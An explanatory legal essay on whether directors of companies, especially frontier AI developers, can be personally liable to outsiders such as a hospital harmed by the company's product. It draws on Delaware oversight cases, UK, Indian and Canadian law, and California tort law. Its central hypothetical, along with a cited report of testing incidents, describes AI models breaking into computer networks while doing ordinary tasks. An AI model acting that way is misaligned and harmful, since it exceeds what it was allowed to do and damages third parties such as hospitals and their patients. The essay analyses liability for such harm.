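# Can Company Directors Owe Enforceable Duties to People Harmed by Their Products? Nuclear, Space and Frontier AI

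## What would it mean for a director to owe an enforceable duty to outsiders?

The law on directors' liability to outsiders determines when a company's directors must answer personally to someone injured by its products or activities. An outsider (lawyers say "third party") is an injured person who is not the company's shareholder, lender or employee. Normally the injured person has a claim against the company, while the directors owe their main duties to the company itself. Nuclear and space law both have rules for who pays when one accident can hurt thousands of strangers. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now raise the same problem.

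Three duties are easily confused here: a company can owe a duty to the public, its directors can owe a duty to the company, and its directors can owe a duty to members of the public. A journalist who writes that a board "is responsible" for a disaster could mean any of these, and an injured person's prospects of a successful claim depend heavily on which duty was owed.

### The company, its owners and its managers

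A company is a legal person. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, it comes into being when its founders file a certificate with the state. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes them "a body corporate" from that date. The company can own buildings, sign contracts and appear in court, and it is responsible for its own debts. In *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Ltd. v. King* (2001), the US Supreme Court said the basic purpose of incorporation is to create "a distinct legal entity", with rights and obligations different from those of the people who founded it, own it or work for it.

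A company's legal separateness does not always protect the people who run it. In one case, a claimant sued the boxing promoter Don King under a statute that requires a "person" distinct from the "enterprise", alleging that he ran his company's affairs through racketeering. An appeals court found that King and his company were not distinct, but the Supreme Court disagreed and the suit against King could go ahead.

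When an employee commits a wrong, the company's separate legal identity usually protects the people at the top. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a housing discrimination case, the US Supreme Court held that, absent special circumstances, the company is liable for its employee's wrong but its owners and officers are not, even if they were in charge.

Under the Delaware Code, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs its management. Every director must be a human being, and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any of them. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day. *The Delaware Way*, the state's official guide for lay readers, says the board's jobs include setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing the senior officers.

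One person may be both a director and an officer. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, president Daniela Amodei is to sit on the board's nominations committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, so a director with special responsibility for AI safety may spend most of the week running a different business.

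Limited liability, a narrower idea than separate personality, caps a shareholder's loss at the money already put in. If an investor pays $10,000 for shares in a company that later owes $5 billion and owns $2 billion, the investor loses the $10,000, and the creditors share the $2 billion but cannot claim the investor's house. New York passed the first modern law of this kind in 1811. Britain followed in 1855, despite critics such as Edward William Cox, who complained that it let a man speculate for profit without being responsible for the losses.

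That complaint is easy to answer when the creditor is a bank, because the bank knows it is dealing with a limited company and can charge for the risk or ask the owners for a guarantee. Someone the company injures by accident never had the chance to negotiate, so some scholars would deny shareholders limited liability in cases of personal injury or environmental disaster.

Limited liability does not protect directors in their role as directors. A director who owns no shares doesn't owe the company's debts because those debts belong to the company. Even shareholders, under the Delaware Code, remain liable for "their own conduct or acts". A delivery driver who runs over a pedestrian is personally liable, even if others are liable too. A director can also commit a tort (a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone), though it is hard to say when a boardroom decision counts as one.

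### Four questions and a hospital

Companies and their directors say they have responsibilities to many kinds of people. Whether one of these is an enforceable duty depends on who owes it, to whom, who may sue over it, and for what remedy. Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim "standing". The remedy might be damages (money for the loss), an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop), a fine, or a ban on serving as a director.

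The answers need not all be the same people. A statute might oblige a factory to keep the neighbours' air clean, but allow only a regulator to enforce that duty and send any fine to the treasury. The duty would exist to protect the neighbours, yet they would receive nothing when the factory breached it.

Suppose a developer's safety team sends the board a memo before a launch. The team reports that in tests the new model sometimes broke into computer networks while doing ordinary office work, and asks for three more months to fix this. The directors read the memo and approve the launch anyway. Five weeks later, a haulage firm uses the model to schedule its deliveries. The model breaks into the network of a hospital on one of the routes, corrupts the records there and shuts the operating theatres for nine days. The hospital loses $40 million. It has never bought anything from the developer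 or agreed to its terms of use.

(The model's part in this is not far-fetched. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) describes a series of incidents in which AI models hacked companies and broke into government websites during testing.)

Three different lawsuits could follow. Here is what each claimant would be asserting; a court might reject any of it.

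| | Hospital against company | Shareholders against directors, on the company's behalf | Hospital against directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The company | The directors | The directors |
| To whom? | The hospital | The company | The hospital |
| Who may sue? | The hospital | The company, or shareholders in its place | The hospital |
| For what remedy? | Damages from the company | Damages paid to the company | Damages from the directors personally |

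In the hospital's suit against the company, the memo is evidence and the directors are at most witnesses. Petrin, a professor of corporate governance in Toronto, observes in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that suits over harm from AI are already accumulating, including suits over chatbots, social media algorithms and self-driving cars. Petrin also describes an "outside in" effect, in which a company's exposure to claims by injured outsiders can lead indirectly to claims that its directors failed in their duties to the company.

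Those indirect claims often take the form of a derivative suit. Suppose the developer pays the hospital its $40 million and loses another $100 million in cancelled contracts. The directors' decision has cost the company $140 million, so the claim against them belongs to the company. But the board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors rarely choose to sue themselves. Courts therefore let a shareholder, under certain conditions, bring the claim on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company.

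The hospital cannot start this suit, has no say in whether the shareholders settle it cheaply, and receives no damages from it. The directors would even owe less if the developer had avoided paying the hospital, because the company would have lost less.

To sue the directors itself, the hospital must show that they, as well as the company, owed it a duty. If it can, it brings the claim in its own right and keeps any damages.

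### Who ends up paying

An outsider who sues a director may still be unable to reach the director's own money. Companies have long protected their directors from paying personally, partly so that people will agree to serve.

An exculpation clause in a company's charter frees directors from damages for carelessness. The drafters of Delaware's 1986 law on these clauses presented it as a response to changes in the market for directors' insurance, which had become a fairly standard condition of the job (their synopsis is in The Lipton Archive's *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification*, 1986). Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* borrows the word "ubiquitous" to describe such clauses today. In August 2022 Delaware let companies extend the protection to officers, but only against shareholders' direct suits (*Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole*, 2023), so officers still have to pay damages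 for carelessness in derivative suits.

The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, knowing breaches of the law or improper personal gain. It removes only damages, so a court can still issue an injunction, as National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* (2023) notes of the officers' version. Under the Delaware Code, it covers only a director's or officer's liability "to the corporation or its stockholders", so it does not cover liability to an outsider such as the hospital.

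Under indemnification, by contrast, the director remains liable but the company pays. If an outsider sues, a Delaware company may cover the director's legal costs and any judgment or settlement, provided the director acted in good faith and in a way that he or she reasonably believed to be in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. A director could meet this test without considering the hospital at all. The company can advance the legal costs during the case in return for the director's promise to repay them if it turns out that he or she doesn't qualify.

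In a derivative suit, the company may cover directors' legal expenses but cannot cover the judgment, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*. If it could, the directors would pay the company and the company would give the money back.

Directors' liability insurance fills some of the gaps. Under the Delaware Code, a company may buy its directors a policy against liabilities that arise from their position, including ones that it has no power to indemnify. How much protection this gives depends on the policy's limit and exclusions, and on whether any insurer will sell one. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers have been retreating from AI risks in general and notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Insurers may or may not pull back from directors' policies as well.

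As long as the developer is solvent, it may therefore make little difference to the hospital's finances whether it wins against the company or the board, because the company probably pays either way.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

A rich developer could easily absorb the hospital's loss. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figures from the company's filing for its public share offering. Forty million dollars is about 0.03 percent of that total.

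In a different case, the model damages 1,000 hospitals, each loses $40 million, and the developer is a smaller one with $10 billion in assets. Total losses are $40 billion, so even if the hospitals are the only creditors, each recovers only $10 million. Limited liability prevents them from claiming the shareholders' other assets. Anything recovered in a derivative suit goes to the company and is shared among all its creditors. (There may be many of them. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.) Because the company is insolvent, its promise to indemnify its directors is worth little, so the director and the insurer would have to pay a judgment against the director.

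The hospitals' own claim against the directors matters most here, because it reaches assets that the other two suits either cannot reach or would pass through the company first. If seven directors have $50 million each and are covered by a $300 million insurance policy, the hospitals could recover at most $650 million, or $650,000 each. That would bring each hospital's total to $10.65 million towards a loss of $40 million. As compensation, the claim adds little, since it covers less than 2% of each hospital's loss.

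The better argument is that a claim against the directors would give the people who vote on the launch something of their own to lose. Suppose the three-month delay the safety team requested would cost the developer $200 million and lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The delay would prevent an expected $400 million in total losses (one percent of $40 billion), so it is well worth it. But the company has only $10 billion to lose, so the delay would save it only $100 million, and launching looks cheaper. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, because harm beyond what it can pay costs it nothing more.

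Personal liability would give directors only an imperfect incentive to prevent harm. A director with $50 million can't pay damages beyond that amount, and insurance weakens the incentive further, at least until the policy runs out, which it may well do. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

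The drawback is that directors who fear for their savings may turn down risks worth taking. The State of Delaware guide defends the lenient treatment of directors on the ground that rational shareholders would not want them to fear being second-guessed over risks taken in good faith. This is a sound reason for shareholders to be lenient with directors who risk the shareholders' money, but a much weaker reason for a hospital that never held a share to bear the loss.

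## Do directors' duties to their company protect anyone else?

Directors normally owe no duty of loyalty even to their company's individual shareholders. In *Percival v Wright* (1902), some shareholders of Nixon's Navigation Co. asked the company to find buyers for their shares, and several directors bought them at £12 10s each, a price based on an independent valuation. The directors did not mention that the board was negotiating to sell the whole company, a deal that would have made the shares much more valuable. The sellers sued and lost because the judge held that directors owe their duties to the company, not to individual shareholders.

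Later courts made exceptions, such as when a director knows that a particular shareholder relies on his or her guidance. But the rule remains in section 170 of the UK's Companies Act 2006.

A duty owed to one party can benefit another. If a haulage firm orders its drivers to stay below 50 miles an hour to save fuel, pedestrians are safer, but they cannot sue a driver merely for disobeying the order. Directors' duties to their company could incidentally protect outsiders in the same way. How well they do depends on what the duties require and who chooses to enforce them.

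### Thinking about the community

Under section 172 of the Companies Act, directors must act in the way they honestly consider most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (usually the shareholders) as a whole. In doing so, they must "have regard to" other matters, including the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, and the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment. Hospitals are part of the community, so a British board would have to consider them when deciding whether to launch a model that might damage them.

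Section 172 would require the directors to do little more than consider the factors it lists. The aim is still to benefit the shareholders, and the directors decide how much weight each factor deserves. If they honestly concluded that a small risk to hospitals was worth running because a three-month delay would lose the market to a competitor, they would have complied with the section.

The environmental law charity ClientEarth tried to get a court to review this kind of judgement. Its 27 shares in Shell entitled it to ask for permission to bring a derivative suit against the company's eleven directors over their handling of climate change. It sought a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an order requiring them to adopt a lawful strategy, but no damages.

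Because the suit was derivative, ClientEarth had to allege harm to Shell rather than to people whose homes might flood. It argued that the board's plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050 left the company exposed to falling oil demand and tighter regulation, partly because the plan had no interim target for absolute emissions from the fuel Shell's customers burn.

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the High Court judge, Trower (2023), dismissed the application at the first stage, before Shell's directors had to file any evidence. A director breaches section 172 only by acting in bad faith, so one who acts on "an honest but unreasonable and mistaken belief" about the company's interests does not breach it. A decision may be so irrational that a court infers dishonesty from it, but the irrationality is not itself a breach.

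Directors also owe the company a duty of reasonable care under section 174, and acting honestly is not enough to meet it. But ClientEarth had to show that the directors had no reasonable basis for thinking their actions were in Shell's interests, and its extensive evidence did not show that. The order it wanted was also too vague to enforce, and a judge would have had to keep deciding whether Shell was running its business as ordered.

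Trower's treatment of ClientEarth's motives matters most for outsiders. A court deciding whether to let a derivative suit continue must consider whether the shareholder is acting in good faith. Trower accepted that ClientEarth genuinely believed its claim would benefit Shell, but asked whether it would have sued without its own policy agenda. ClientEarth held only 27 shares yet proposed a huge and expensive case, which he said gave rise to "a very clear inference" that its real interest lay elsewhere. The other shareholders mostly backed the board. In 2021, 88.4 percent of votes cast supported the climate strategy, and a year later 80 percent supported the progress report.

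So an outsider has no standing, and buying a few shares to get it is evidence of an improper motive. The hospital would do even worse than ClientEarth on this test, because it really would be suing for its own benefit.

Outsiders had more success suing Shell itself. In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie persuaded a Dutch court to order the company to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030 (an appeal court overturned that target in 2024). ClientEarth argued that Shell's directors were breaching their duties by failing to prepare to comply with the order. Trower replied that directors owe an English company no separate duty to ensure that it obeys a foreign court. They owe only their general duties, which require them to decide in good faith what is best for the company. A judgment against the company is therefore another factor for directors to weigh, but it does not create a duty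 to the outsider who won it.

### Delaware's duty to pay attention

American shareholders who sue after a disaster usually rely on Delaware's oversight duty, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up and heed a system for monitoring the company's main risks. The duty began with a case about a health care company that paid doctors.

Caremark provided treatments such as infusions and growth hormone. Federal law forbade it to pay for referrals of patients covered by the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. In 1994 prosecutors alleged that it had paid a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million, partly disguised as research grants and consulting fees, to distribute one of its drugs. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million to public bodies, private insurers and others. Its shareholders brought a derivative suit to recover the money from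 the directors.

The parties in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* settled, and the judge, Allen (1996), had to decide whether the settlement was fair. He wrote that to supervise a company, directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about compliance reaches them, and that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable. He saw a "very low probability" that Caremark's directors had breached any such duty, and approved a settlement under which they paid nothing. Caremark did promise to set up a compliance committee and to tell every patient in writing about its financial ties to whoever had referred them. That disclosure was useful to patients, who were outsiders, even though the lawsuit was not about them.

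In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted and refined Allen's approach. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the oversight duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, they must know that they are not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because they had a reporting system and no reason to think it was failing.

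The court also classified the breach as disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect directors from paying damages for it. But this classification means shareholders have to prove the directors' state of mind.

For years hardly anyone managed this. Then, in 2015, the ice cream maker Blue Bell had a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued, and the trial court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). According to the complaint, the board of a company that made nothing but food had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no procedure for getting managers' warnings to the directors. Blue Bell argued that its managers dealt with food safety and that regulators inspected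 its plants. According to the summary of the ruling in Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), a board that leaves compliance entirely to management may be failing in its own duty.

Before taking the decision to sue away from the board, a shareholder must also plead specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not make that decision impartially. One way is to show that those directors face a substantial likelihood of being held liable. Shareholders find such facts by using their right to inspect certain internal company records. An injured outsider has no such right and must file a lawsuit before it can demand documents.

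### Boeing, twice

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In the derivative suit that followed, shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject and had no procedure for getting safety reports from managers. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem and let the fleet keep flying without asking whether it was safe. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim against the directors to proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had set up no system for monitoring safety and had then failed to treat the first crash as a warning.

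The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the roles of chief executive and chair.

Divided among the 346 people who died, $237.5 million would have come to about $686,000 each. Their families received none of it, because the claim belonged to Boeing. They were compensated by the company, through their own lawsuits and through its agreements with prosecutors. One of these, in 2025, required it to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families and beneficiaries. (Shareholders of TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, likewise sued its directors for money that would go to the company.)

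On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit flew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing's workers had opened the panel, known as a door plug, to reach faulty rivets. They removed four bolts, forgot to put them back, and closed the plug without an inspection or a record of the removal. The aircraft landed safely, but eight people had minor injuries. Regulators grounded 171 aircraft and limited Boeing's production.

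Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former directors and officers on Boeing's behalf. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes their theory as stiffer liability for a company that misbehaves, reforms and then fails again. On August 13, 2026, the judge who had allowed the first claim dismissed the second. Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that this time the board had plainly been paying attention to safety. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers sent the board and the committee reports on problems ranging from inexperienced workers to debris left inside aircraft.

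The shareholders had obtained these reports and recited them over 95 pages of their complaint. They argued that nearly every one was a red flag, meaning a warning so clear that a director who ignores it must be consciously disregarding their duty. Zurn found that none qualified. Some reports described ordinary business difficulties, such as trouble hiring skilled workers after the pandemic. Others mentioned letters from the regulator without revealing their subject, or concerned problems unrelated to the door plug, such as the use of unapproved parts.

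The hardest reports to dismiss concerned "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Managers told the board in 2023 that improper stamping had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet led to meaningful improvement. Zurn saw a persistent problem that managers were investigating and trying to fix with training and better tools. Directors who rely on such an effort are not acting in bad faith, even if it fails.

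Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented the defendants, report that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot simply amend their complaint and try again. Yim, Cohen and Weiden write that the decision appears to narrow directors' and officers' potential liability for failures of oversight (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*). The decision is also consistent with earlier cases, since the duty only ever required directors to try to oversee the company.

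The reforms that shareholders won in the first case produced much of the paperwork that defeated the second. This is less perverse than it sounds, because Zurn was worried that treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty would give boards a reason to ask for fewer reports. A board that hears about safety at every meeting also probably runs a safer company than one that never asks, so passengers may well have gained from the first lawsuit. But the lawsuit only made the board more attentive, and an attentive board can still let an aircraft leave the factory with bolts missing.

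### Risky or illegal

Zurn also relied on a distinction between business risk and legal risk. Directors have wide freedom to decide how much business risk to take, and no Delaware court has held them liable solely for failing to monitor it. But they may not break the law, and a director who knowingly causes the company to do so for profit is disloyal even if the company makes money from it.

The standard example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose shareholders sued after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. They alleged that the chief executive knowingly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs and that the board went along with it. A Delaware judge thought the claim of bad faith plausible. The Boeing shareholders similarly alleged that the board had approved production targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn rejected the argument because they had not shown that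 the targets broke any law, and because Boeing had delayed production increases when problems arose.

Directors' duty to their company comes closest to protecting outsiders when the law requires the company to protect them. Miners, for example, cannot enforce the directors' duty of loyalty, but if a legislature has passed a law for the miners' safety, the directors may not treat the fines for breaking it as just another cost. Without such a law, the directors may treat the same danger as a business risk and weigh it against profit.

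How far the oversight duty protects outsiders from AI developers therefore depends heavily on how much safety law there is. If no statute forbade a developer to release a model that sometimes breaks into computer networks, the directors who read the safety team's memo and launched anyway could say that they had received a report, considered it and made a business decision. The shareholders would answer that this warning, unlike most of Boeing's, described exactly the harm that followed, and that breaking into a hospital's network is a crime. But it is far from clear that the developer commits that crime when a customer is using the model and nobody intended the break-in. The shareholders would have a much stronger case if a statute had required the developer to fix the fault before release.

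A board that had never arranged to hear about safety tests would face a different problem, because it would resemble Blue Bell's board. The oversight duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to ask for the memo but a weaker reason to follow its advice.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote on May 14 that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that a board failed to oversee the risks of AI. Shareholders have begun to file related suits elsewhere. In November, Eslinger (2026) reported on a derivative suit in a California federal court against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The suit alleges that the directors are ignoring red flags that the company is misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints.

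These are so far only allegations, but they fit the pattern of the Delaware cases because they concern breaches of existing law on copyright and biometric data rather than the general dangers of AI. The alleged loss is the cost to Alphabet of a "tidal wave of litigation". Artists and people whose voices Google allegedly used are bringing that litigation, but the derivative suit is about what their claims cost Alphabet, not the harm done to them.

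### Are the victims creditors?

Directors must consider creditors as well as shareholders when a company is running out of money. If the company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders have little left to lose from gambling with its remaining assets, and the creditors would bear the losses.

The UK Supreme Court set out the British rule in *BTI v Sequana* (2022). In May 2009 a company called AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent at the time, but it faced a bill of uncertain size for cleaning up a polluted American river. It became insolvent almost ten years later. BTI, part of the British American Tobacco group, had taken over AWA's legal claims and sued the directors to recover the dividend.

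The court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once they know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Directors must give those interests more weight as the company's finances worsen, and put them first once liquidation is inevitable. But the duty is still owed to the company, and it concerns the creditors as a body. BTI lost because AWA's insolvency was not probable in May 2009.

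People harmed by a company can be its creditors under English law. Someone with a tort claim may share in an insolvent company's assets, even if the claim is disputed and its value is not yet known. So a hospital becomes a creditor, for this purpose, when the model corrupts its records. But when the directors are deciding whether to launch, the hospital is only someone who might be harmed later, and the duty does not cover it.

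Requiring insolvency to be probable causes a further problem. Suppose a board thinks the company's model has a 3 percent chance of causing $40 billion in damage, four times what the company owns. Insolvency is then not probable, so the directors need not consider creditors' interests. The rule works for companies in slow financial decline, but it does little about a small chance of an enormous accident, when outsiders are most likely to go unpaid.

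The duty becomes useful after the accident. The smaller developer, whose model damaged 1,000 hospitals, has $10 billion in assets. If its directors now paid out $2 billion of that as a dividend, they would reduce each hospital's share from $10 million to $8 million. A liquidator could sue the directors to recover the $2 billion. This protects the company's remaining assets, but it does not make the directors liable for causing the damage or let any one hospital sue for itself. Delaware likewise does not let creditors of an insolvent company sue its directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty, though they may bring a derivative suit.

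### Naming the community in the statute

Some countries' company laws go further and name other groups whose interests directors should serve. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) arranges such laws on a scale from "shareholder primacy" to "stakeholder value", with examples from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India. The article is about companies that adopt AI, such as the haulage firm in the hospital example, and the workers they might replace. It concludes that employees have an "exceptionally limited ability" to enforce directors' duties. People with no connection to the company are unlikely to be better able to enforce them than employees are.

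India's law has some of the broadest wording. Section 166(2) of its Companies Act 2013 requires directors to act in good faith in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. Read literally, this ranks the hospital's interests equally with the shareholders', whereas the British section requires directors only to consider the community when acting for the shareholders' benefit.

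The enforcement provisions are much narrower. As passed in 2013, the Act punishes a breach with a fine of between 100,000 and 500,000 rupees (at most a few thousand dollars), which goes to the state. A court may take up the offence only on a complaint from the companies registrar, a shareholder or someone authorised by the central government. The Act also created class actions in which directors may have to pay damages, but only shareholders and depositors can bring them, so being injured does not entitle a hospital to file a complaint or bring a class action.

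In December 2025 India's Supreme Court drew on section 166(2) in *Ranjitsinh*, a case about power lines that kill the great Indian bustard, a critically endangered bird. Conservationists had brought the case in the public interest to make the authorities protect the species. The court reasoned that a company's social responsibility includes responsibility for the environment. The ruling supports the idea that Indian directors' duties extend beyond shareholders, and a future claimant will surely quote it, but it did not order a director to pay damages to an injured person.

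(American public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, also separate the people a duty mentions from those who can enforce it.)

Canada's leading case, *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008), arose from a plan to buy the telecommunications company BCE largely with borrowed money. The plan would have left BCE's subsidiary Bell Canada with heavy debt, and Bell's existing bonds lost about 20 percent of their value. The bondholders objected that the directors had sacrificed their interests to get the shareholders a good price. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them, holding that directors owe their fiduciary duty to the corporation alone. Directors may consider the interests of employees, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment, and should treat those affected fairly, as a responsible corporate citizen would. When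 interests conflict, the directors must decide what is best for the corporation, and courts will respect a reasonable decision.

Canadian law lets a somewhat wider range of people sue than British law does. A judge may let any "proper person" bring a derivative suit, whether or not that person owns shares. Under the oppression remedy, a court can also intervene directly to help someone the company has treated unfairly. That remedy protects the interests of security holders, creditors, directors and officers, and the claimant must show that the company defeated a reasonable expectation. Bondholders, who had chosen to lend and could have negotiated better terms, failed this test. A hospital that had never dealt with the company would first have to show that it was a creditor, and then what it had reasonably expected of the company.

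The court in *BCE* left outsiders one other possible claim, based on directors' duty to take reasonable care. The Canadian statute imposes this duty in addition to the duty of loyalty, and the court said that directors do not owe it only to the corporation. But the statute gives an injured person no independent right to sue for a breach, so the claim has to come from the ordinary law of tort.

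## When can an injured outsider sue a director personally?

Tort law applies to directors as it does to anyone else who works for a company. A director who personally commits a tort, orders one or takes part in one is liable alongside the company, and the injured person may sue either or both. But a director isn't liable for an employee's tort merely because they hold office.

American lawyers call this the personal-participation rule. The California Law Revision Commission, which advises the state's legislature, interprets participation broadly in its comments on nonprofit associations, including both carelessly letting an unfit driver use a vehicle and telling someone else to commit a tort. Boardroom decisions are harder to classify because directors mostly vote and other people carry out what they decide.

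### The lights at Village Green

The leading American case on this problem is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986), decided by the Supreme Court of California. It concerned a condominium complex of 92 buildings in Los Angeles. The owners belonged to a nonprofit association whose board controlled the shared grounds. In 1980 the complex suffered a wave of burglaries, robberies and car thefts. The association used its newsletter to urge residents to keep their porch lights on.

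That April someone burgled the home of a resident whom the judgment calls Frances T. She blamed the poor lighting nearby. She and her neighbours asked for more lights. Nothing had happened by August, so she asked again and then put up her own. The site manager told her to take them down because the rules forbade alterations without the board's consent. On October 1 she asked the board to let her keep them until it improved the general lighting. The board refused and gave her until October 6 to remove them.

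She had not yet removed the added lights when the manager told her to stop using them. They shared a circuit with her original outside lights, so she could comply only by switching everything off, which she did on October 8. That night an intruder entered her home in total darkness and raped and robbed her.

She sued the association and its directors, and the trial court dismissed the case. Four judges of the Supreme Court revived her negligence claim against both. They had to assume her allegations were true, so they did not decide whether the directors had been careless.

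The judges distinguished a director's duty to the company from the duty everyone has not to injure other people. Managing the company badly does not by itself wrong an outsider. The claimant has to show either that the director specifically authorised the harmful conduct, directed it or took part in it, or that the director knew, or reasonably should have known, that a hazard under the board's control could injure the claimant, and carelessly failed to act.

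Either way, the claimant must also prove that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew at the time would have acted differently. Because a director's job is difficult, the court required the conduct to be "clearly unreasonable" in the circumstances. A director who reasonably follows expert advice, or reasonably leaves a decision to someone better placed to make it, is not liable. Directors are liable only for their own conduct, so one who voted against the decision can use that as a defence.

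Frances T. alleged both kinds of fault. She claimed that the board's order had made a break-in more likely, and that for about six months the directors had failed to fix lighting they knew to be dangerous.

Liability for inaction could easily become too broad, because there is nearly always something a board might have done. The court therefore held that a general responsibility for running the complex would not have been enough to make the directors personally liable. These directors knew about the specific danger, and only they could remedy it. The judges relied on a 1956 case about a sawmill, in which the manager warned the company's president that a line was badly secured and might fall, as it had before. The president did nothing, the line fell on someone, and the president was personally liable. The court's test also covers hazards that a director did not know about but should have,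 though in both the sawmill case and Frances T.'s, someone had warned the directors.

Chief Justice Bird agreed with the result but thought that liability for inaction required a special relationship between the director and the victim. Bird found one here because the association had a duty to protect residents and had delegated it to the board. Bird saw no need for such a relationship when a director commits a harmful act, since anyone who creates a new danger owes care to everyone it foreseeably threatens.

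The court also upheld the dismissal of Frances T.'s claim for breach of fiduciary duty. The directors' duty to the association allowed them to enforce its rules by ordering the lights off. The same decision could therefore satisfy their duty to the association and still breach their duty to the person it hurt.

(Frances T. was herself a member of the association, which made her more like a shareholder than a complete outsider. The court treated her as a tenant suing her landlord, but it described the directors' duty of care as one they owe to "third persons" in general.)

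### The dissent

Justice Mosk, joined by one other judge, would have dismissed the whole case. Mosk did not think the association was much like a landlord. It made no money from its members, they could take part in running it, and the attack happened inside a private home rather than on the shared grounds.

Mosk's argument about directors matters more for other companies. A California statute requires directors to act in good faith, in what they believe to be the company's interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in their position. A director who does so is not liable for failing to meet a director's obligations. Mosk read this as the only standard for directors, and as somewhat easier to meet than the ordinary tort standard, because the legislature wanted to encourage people to serve. Nearly everything a board does affects both the company and outsiders, so a director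 who has to meet a stricter standard towards outsiders must meet it all the time, and the easier standard becomes useless.

The majority replied that the easier standard exists for claims by investors, who accept the risk of bad business decisions and can put their money elsewhere, whereas the victim of a tort usually has no such choice. Judges are also poorly placed to second-guess a business strategy but have long experience of deciding whether someone's conduct was unreasonably dangerous. Mosk was probably right that the stricter standard is the one that will affect directors in practice, but that is an objection only if directors should have more freedom to endanger people than the company's drivers have.

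In *The Night The Sky Fell*, an article for business lawyers, Runquist (1994) wrote that the events at Village Green had "dramatically increased" the liability of nonprofit directors in California. But the court's reasoning is not limited to nonprofits, and several of its precedents involved ordinary businesses.

The directors who read the safety team's memo and launched the model anyway would be in a worse position than Village Green's board. They voted for the launch, so an injured outsider would not need to show that they had a duty to step in. They knew of the hazard from the memo, and they could hardly claim to have relied on their experts, who had asked for three more months. They could still argue that a prudent person would have launched, or that the haulage firm's use of the model broke the causal link between their decision and the harm.

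The hospital's biggest problem would be that most of its $40 million is likely to be lost income and the cost of restoring its records. The Supreme Court of California noted that courts had mostly limited this sort of personal liability to physical injury. In an earlier case it had refused to make a company's president pay for a client's financial losses, even though the president had taken part in the careless work. A patient who suffered brain damage because an emergency operation came too late would have a stronger claim against the directors.

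### A Delaware board in a California court

If a developer is incorporated in Delaware but has its offices in San Francisco, Delaware law governs the relations between the company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders. This rule is called the internal affairs doctrine. A court in another state therefore applies Delaware law to a derivative suit over a failure of oversight.

Injuring an outsider is not an internal affair of the company, and the US Supreme Court said in *First National City Bank v. Banco Para el Comercio Exterior de Cuba* (1983) that different principles determine the applicable law when outsiders' rights are at stake. In a tort case, a court usually considers where the harmful conduct and the injury took place and which states have an interest. If the board approved the launch in San Francisco and the patient was in a Los Angeles hospital, California law would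 be the natural choice. If the hospital was in Ohio, the parties would probably dispute which state's law applies.

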